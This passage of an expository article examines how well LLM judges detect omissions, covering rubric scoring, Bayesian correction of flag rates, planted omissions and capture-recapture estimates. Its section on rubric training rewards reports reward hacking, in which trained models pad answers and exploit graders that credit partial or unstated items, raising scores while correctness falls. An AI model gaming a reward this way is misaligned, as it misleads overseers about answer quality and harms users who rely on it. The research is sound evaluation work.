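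Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a way to report conflicts between the record and the texts. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often detected the conflict, or could when prompted. The other judges used it three times at most.

A developer could instead have a program look up the record and a judge read only the texts, then flag an answer if either check finds a problem. The published counts allow a rough comparison. With Gemma as the judge, this method would have caught 37 of the 48 errors, compared with 29 using the warning, but it would have raised six false alarms on the updated documents instead of one. With each of the other three judges, it would have caught the same number of errors as the warning did, or one more.

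The experiment covers 36 distinct links from one collection, and the errors are wrong citations, not omissions. The record also contains a statement about the document in question, while a rubric contains nothing about problems it doesn't list. A judge might therefore rely less on a problem's absence from a rubric than these judges relied on the record. Still, a developer who gives a judge nine problems and asks whether the review is complete can't assume that the judge will look for a tenth.

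### Rubric scores as training rewards

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that score well on a rubric. A model trained on the nine-item rubric would get no reward for finding the other three problems.

Scoring against a list can also reward padding. Without a penalty, any guess that might match a listed problem raises the expected score. A guess with a 10% chance of matching a 2-point problem raises it by 0.1 × 2/20 = 0.01. With the −2 criterion for false problems, the first such guess changes the expected score by (0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 2)/20 = −0.08. But the criterion can apply only once, so after one wrong guess, further guesses raise the expected score again. A penalty for each false problem would stop the padding, but if the judge treats the list as exhaustive, the penalty would also teach the model not to mention the three real problems that the lawyer forgot.

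*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this imbalance in real rubrics. In the rubrics used for training, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% was on criteria about correctness or things to avoid. On HealthBench, the figures were 76.1% and 22.5%.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions using a capable grader, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those from before training. With the rubric, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training made the answers worse overall, even though the judges rated them more complete. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10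 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers also became much longer and contained more false claims.

With a weaker grader, even the gain on the rubric was partly illusory. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, the three frontier models all rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the causes across all their training runs. In 36.0% of the rejected cases, the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, and in 34.6% it had credited the answer with something it didn't state. So a list doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a missing item, particularly once a model has learned which incomplete answers the judge accepts.

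*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score on criteria for specific conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires the answer not to bury the advice to seek care.

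The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes affected the reward. Naming one additional specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A model can therefore more than offset a critical omission by mentioning something easy.

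Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the contract's three serious problems formed one group, a review that omitted only the unlimited liability would lose all 9 points instead of 3, and its score would be 0.55 instead of 0.85. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria. The full method, which adds a condition that cancels each group's credit, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model did the grading for both sets of criteria, so no physician has confirmed the size of these effects.

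*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same easy points every time. Neither method rewards an item that isn't on the list.

Length also affects comparisons between finished models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports scores with a correction that OpenAI introduced for a professional version of HealthBench:

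$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c(\ell - 2000),$$

where $s$ is the original score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters and $c$ is a constant. On the benchmark's hard questions, with $c = 7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, KMed-31B scores 25.3 out of 100 after the correction and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2. Their answers average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters. Working backwards from these figures, KMed-31B would have been ahead without the correction, by roughly 42 to 39.

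The correction removes the advantage of padding, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not improve their score on the consensus criteria. The correction also penalizes every unlisted sentence as if it were padding. With this constant, adding a 200-character warning that the patient needs but the physicians didn't think to list lowers the score by about 1.6 points out of 100.

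## Estimating what a passing answer still misses

A developer usually can't prove that an answer is complete, because her list of required items may have gaps and the judge may overlook items on it. She can still estimate how many passing answers are incomplete if she knows the judge's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the share of all answers that are incomplete.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

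Suppose 30% of a model's answers are incomplete, and a judge detects 24.6% of those and wrongly flags 2.7% of the complete ones, as list-then-check did on constructed clinical notes. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would on average sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 73.8 | 226.2 | 300 |
| Complete | 18.9 | 681.1 | 700 |
| All | 92.7 | 907.3 | 1,000 |

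Bayes' rule gives the same result as reading down the columns. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are incomplete, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{incomplete} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.246}{0.3 \times 0.246 + 0.7 \times 0.027} \approx 0.80,$$

$$P(\text{incomplete} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi (1-d)}{\pi (1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.754}{0.3 \times 0.754 + 0.7 \times 0.973} \approx 0.25.$$

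A flag raises the chance that an answer is incomplete from 30% to 80%, but a pass only lowers it to 25%, because the judge passes 75% of incomplete answers as well as 97% of complete ones. For a pass to lower the chance to 5%, the judge would have to flag about 88% of incomplete answers while still passing 97% of complete ones.

These results depend heavily on the share of answers that were incomplete to begin with. If only 5% were incomplete, the same judge's flags would be right 32% of the time, and 3.9% of the answers it passed would be incomplete. A developer could then truthfully advertise that 96% of passed answers are complete, although 95% were complete before any judging. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes this point with a formula for the errors left among answers that nobody reviews. In the notation above, with $b$ as the share of answers flagged, the remaining error rate is $\pi(1-d)/(1-b)$.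 With the original 30% share, this is $0.3 \times 0.754 / 0.9073$, or 25% again. Once $\pi$ and $b$ are fixed, the detection rate determines the remaining error rate, so reporting both rates provides no more evidence than reporting one.

The judge's detection and false-alarm rates can also change. On real notes, the same list-then-check rule detected 51.7% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 22.4%. If 30% of the notes were incomplete, a flagged note would have a 50% chance of containing an omission, and a note that passed would have a 21% chance.

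### Correcting the count for a whole batch

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know which answers are incomplete, only how many, for example to compare two versions of a model. The judge's raw count is a poor guide. In the example above it flags 9.27% of answers when 30% are incomplete. But if she knows the judge's error rates, she can work backwards. The flag rate $q$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

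$$q = \pi d + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f} = \frac{0.0927 - 0.027}{0.246 - 0.027} = 0.30.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and credits the estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the correction in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, which compares the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. On 164 pairs of criticisms that people had labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. After the correction, about 3% of the pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers matched. These figures imply that GPT-5.4 had matched nearly 6% of those pairs before the correction, so about half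 of its matches were false.

That example also shows how sensitive the correction is to small errors in the false-alarm rate when the thing being counted is rare. If GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate had really been 6% instead of 3.2%, a difference of at most five of the 164 labelled pairs, the corrected figure would have been about zero. Kim and colleagues' confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty.

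The same problem affects the clinical notes. Fox and colleagues measured the 2.7% false-alarm rate on only 112 complete notes, so the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%. With a flag rate of 9.27%, the corrected estimate of the share of notes that are incomplete is 35% at the lower end of that interval and 10% at the upper end. Uncertainty about the detection rate widens this range.

A small denominator magnifies measurement errors. For list-then-check, $d - f$ is 0.219, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the estimate by 4.6 points. For the whole-answer judge that detected 42.3% of omissions with 32.1% false alarms, $d - f$ is 0.102, so the same error shifts the estimate by nearly 10 points.

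Correcting with rates measured on other data can give an impossible result. If 30% of real notes were incomplete, list-then-check would flag 31.2% of all real notes at its real-note rates. A developer who corrected that percentage with the rates from the constructed notes would estimate that $(0.312 - 0.027)/0.219$, or 130%, of the notes were incomplete.

Estimates can also fall below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether models recommend titles that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of such titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies AI agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the correction gives zero or less whatever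 the error rates.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that measuring the rates once and applying them to every model assumes the judge behaves the same way on each model's answers. Across the three commercial scribes, the false-alarm rate of the single prompt with reasoning ranged from 30% to 71%, even though the cutoff was unchanged.

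Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make the correction more stable. They estimate all three quantities together, rather than fixing the judge's error rates first, using a small set of answers with human labels and a large set that only the judge has graded. They restrict the detection and false-alarm rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, which adds some bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives they tested, and a version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. Both versions still need human-labelled answers.

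A judge's total can be correct even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so its count was off by only 8 although 24 verdicts were wrong. The total also depends on what the human labellers count as an omission. In the companion study of commercial scribes, changing the review instructions raised the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%.

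### Planting omissions

To measure a detection rate, a researcher needs answers that she knows are incomplete. She can make them by taking answers that experts have accepted as complete and deleting a known item from each. She then mixes these with untouched answers so that she can measure false alarms too. Chen and colleagues deleted words from answer keys in this way, and Fox and colleagues deleted facts from notes.

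A planted omission can be easier to find than a natural one because the deletion leaves a trace. A contract review may jump from point 6 to point 8, or refer to "the cap discussed above" when that discussion is gone. Careful editing removes such traces, but choosing which items to delete is still a problem.

Models don't omit items at random. Suppose a model reliably reports the contract's eight easy problems but usually misses the four hard ones. Suppose also that a judge would notice a missing easy problem 90% of the time and a missing hard one 20% of the time. If the researcher deletes one problem at random from a complete review, the judge will notice about 67% of the deletions. But the reviews the model writes lack hard problems, and when only one is missing, the judge will notice it 20% of the time. The planted test would be more realistic if the researcher mostly deleted problems that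 the model tends to miss.

Natural omissions can be easier to detect when there are several in one answer. If a judge has an independent 0.246 probability of noticing each missing item, it will flag 43% of answers missing two items and 57% of those missing three. This may partly explain why list-then-check had a higher detection rate on real notes, since a real note may lack several facts.

The difficulty of a planted test also depends partly on how it is designed. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist. On an earlier version of the test, judges' scores correlated with the true scores at 0.99 to 1.00. Zhu then made the test harder, usually by replacing a missing point with a sentence of similar length on the same topic that made a different claim. On this version, Claude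 Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so almost all of its errors made answers look more complete than they were.

A researcher can use planted omissions to estimate how many natural ones exist. Suppose a judge finds 10 of 25 planted omissions in a batch of answers, along with 12 natural ones that an expert confirms. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the judge has found 40% of the natural omissions, and the batch contains about 30. The estimate only works if that assumption holds, which is in doubt.

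### Counting what two reviewers both find

Capture–recapture compares what two reviewers find independently, so it doesn't require planting. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

Suppose two reviewers independently find 8 and 6 of the contract's problems, with 4 in common. The first reviewer found 4 of the second reviewer's 6 problems, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the problems, then her 8 problems imply a total of 12. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the numbers the reviewers found and $m$ as the number they share,

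$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12.$$

Together, the reviewers have found 10 different problems, so an estimated two remain, although neither reviewer can say what they are. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict from overlapping lists, traces this formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that software engineers adopted the approach in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains that the approach helps in deciding whether to stop inspecting or continue.

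With so few problems, the estimate is imprecise even if its assumptions hold. A common variant, the Chapman estimator, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 11.6 for the contract. Its standard error is 1.8, and the approximate 95% interval runs from 8 to 15. The reviewers have already found 10 problems, so between zero and about five could remain.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers may not be independent. If the second reviewer's 6 problems are all among the first reviewer's 8, the estimate is $8 \times 6 / 6 = 8$. Four problems remain, even though the estimate equals the number already found. The more the reviewers overlook the same problems, the more the estimate understates how many remain.

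This can happen even if the reviewers never influence each other, because some problems are harder for everyone. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.9 probability of finding each of 6 obvious problems and a 0.1 probability of finding each of the other 6, which are subtle. On average, each reviewer finds 6 problems and they share about 4.9, which gives an estimated total of about 7.3. Together they have found about 7.1, so the estimate again suggests that almost nothing is left.

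Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one reviewer concentrates on liability and the other on payment, they will share few problems and the formula will overestimate the total. False reports also raise the estimate: if the first reviewer lists two harmless clauses as well and nobody removes them, it goes from 12 to $10 \times 6/4 = 15$. Someone therefore has to check that each reported problem is real and decide whether differently worded reports describe the same one.

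In software inspections, underestimation was the main problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared the models' estimates with data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the underestimates were substantial.

### Applying the method to language models

Using several runs of a model as the reviewers is an obvious way to get more than two. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does something similar to estimate how many useful changes to a prompt its searches haven't yet found. It uses a formula for repeated samples,

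$$\hat N = S + \frac{f_1 (f_1 - 1)}{2 (f_2 + 1)},$$

where $S$ is the number of different items found so far, $f_1$ is the number found exactly once and $f_2$ the number found exactly twice. Many items that turned up only once suggest that more are still to come. If several readings of the contract found nine problems, four of them once and one of them twice, the estimate would be $9 + 12/4 = 12$.

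The paper describes this estimate as a lower bound, and adds that it covers only what the same sampling process has not yet drawn. After enough readings, every problem the model can find will have appeared several times, $f_1$ will fall to zero, and the formula will estimate that nothing is missing. The formula estimates only how many problems this model could find with this prompt, and the contract may contain far more.

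Changing the search method may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched a sample of 2,000 prediction markets once by keyword and once by meaning. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common. The Chapman estimate was 91, with an interval from 78 to 104. The paper doesn't treat this as a population total, because the estimate is too low if the two searches tend to find the same markets.

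Using different models should make the readings more independent, but not fully independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

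Other tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models tested got six of them wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and the evidence for shared errors was not statistically significant for every pair of models.

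*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts the cases where two models give the same wrong answer as a share of all cases where at least one is wrong, because agreement on wrong answers alone doesn't show how often they fail together. A similar measure for omissions would be the number of items both reviewers missed divided by the number that at least one missed. In the contract example with 4 shared problems, this is 2 out of 8, or 25%. When the second reviewer finds only problems that the first also found, it is 4 out of 6, or 67%. A developer can calculate this measure only on test cases where she already has the full list of problems.

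Also, two models that choose the same wrong option won't necessarily overlook the same item. The study by Kim and colleagues is closer to a completeness judge's task because reviewers had to find problems in a paper without a list. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

Each of these percentages is the share of matching pairs, $m/(n_1 n_2)$, and its reciprocal is the capture–recapture estimate. That gives about 5 problems that a reviewer could raise in a typical paper when both reviewers are AIs, and about 32 when both are human. The estimate of 5 is clearly too low, since a single human review contained 8.8 criticisms on average.

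Some of this difference comes from the study's design. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, which probably concentrated the reviews on the most important points and increased the overlap. Human reviewers may also overlap unusually little because editors choose them for different expertise, which would make 32 too high. These factors affect the coverage figures less. One AI reviewer made 26.9% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made, and three AI reviewers together made 46.3%. If the three had been independent and every criticism equally easy to think of, they would have made 61%.

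A second or third model can still help find omissions. One confirmed problem that the others missed shows that a review was incomplete, whether or not the models are independent. Independence matters when a developer wants to conclude from the overlap between the models' findings that little is left to find. An estimate of what remains, if it comes from language models, is best treated as a minimum.

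### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

A judge can be consistent and still be poor at judging, so repeating its judgements doesn't measure its quality, even though this takes little effort and no expert labels. A judge that passes every answer, for example, always agrees with itself. The eight simple judges that Fox and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on the same note in repeated runs 93.2% of the time, although they could barely distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones.

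This also limits the value of repeated passes. In the first example, if the judge's errors were independent across runs, three passes would lower the chance that an answer is incomplete from 30% to about 17%. If the runs always gave the same verdict, the chance would stay at 25%, the level after one pass, however many times the judge passed the answer. Repeating one prompt mostly measures the randomness in how a model picks its words. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both gave their shared wrong answers consistently.

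More elaborate statistics have the same weakness. Zhu calculated KR-20, a measure from educational testing of how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the same rate of judging errors, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

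Agreement between different judges is somewhat better evidence, because comparing them can expose a judge that grades unusually. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges of an AI coach for dental-hygiene students and found that one reported hallucinations that the other four did not. No expert has yet graded the coach's answers, and the paper presents such comparisons only as a way to choose judges for expert review, because judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

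### What a validation report should contain

A report on a completeness judge should give separate detection rates for omissions and commissions. Suppose a judge detects 90% of commissions and 25% of omissions. Its overall detection rate is 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 83.5% on a test with nine commissions for every omission. A developer who saw only the overall rate could not tell that the judge misses three quarters of omissions.

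The report should give each detection rate together with the false-alarm rate, measured on complete answers with the same cutoff. It should also give the number of answers behind each rate and a confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for the corrected batch rate and a method for composing the labelled set to make that interval narrower. If the developer expects a different share of incomplete answers in use, she can use the detection and false-alarm rates to recalculate how likely a flagged answer is to be incomplete and a passing answer to be complete.

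It should also state how often the judge names the real omission, since a judge can flag an incomplete answer for the wrong reason, as with the advice on weightlifting in pregnancy. It should describe the matching rule too, because the share of list-then-check's flagged notes that named a verified omission fell from 75.6% to 57.8% when Fox and colleagues required more shared words for a match.

Readers also need to know how researchers decided that something was missing. *One note in three* (2026), the companion study of commercial scribes, says that a verified omission rate near zero could mean either that the scribes rarely omit anything important or that the checking procedure rejects real omissions. The study counts a fact as present if it appears anywhere in the note, whereas one widely used scheme counts it as missing if it isn't in the required section. An early version of the study's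 checking panel confirmed 37.3% of suspected errors and the final version confirmed 10.5%, though other things also changed between the two versions.

Whoever labels the answers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed them, and acknowledges that this biases the labels towards the judge's verdicts. That bias would make the judge's error rates look lower than they are.

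For judges that use a checklist, Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge accepts an item the answer lacks and how often it rejects one the answer contains, both overall and for each checklist line. In that test, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. A developer could rewrite those five lines and test the judge again.
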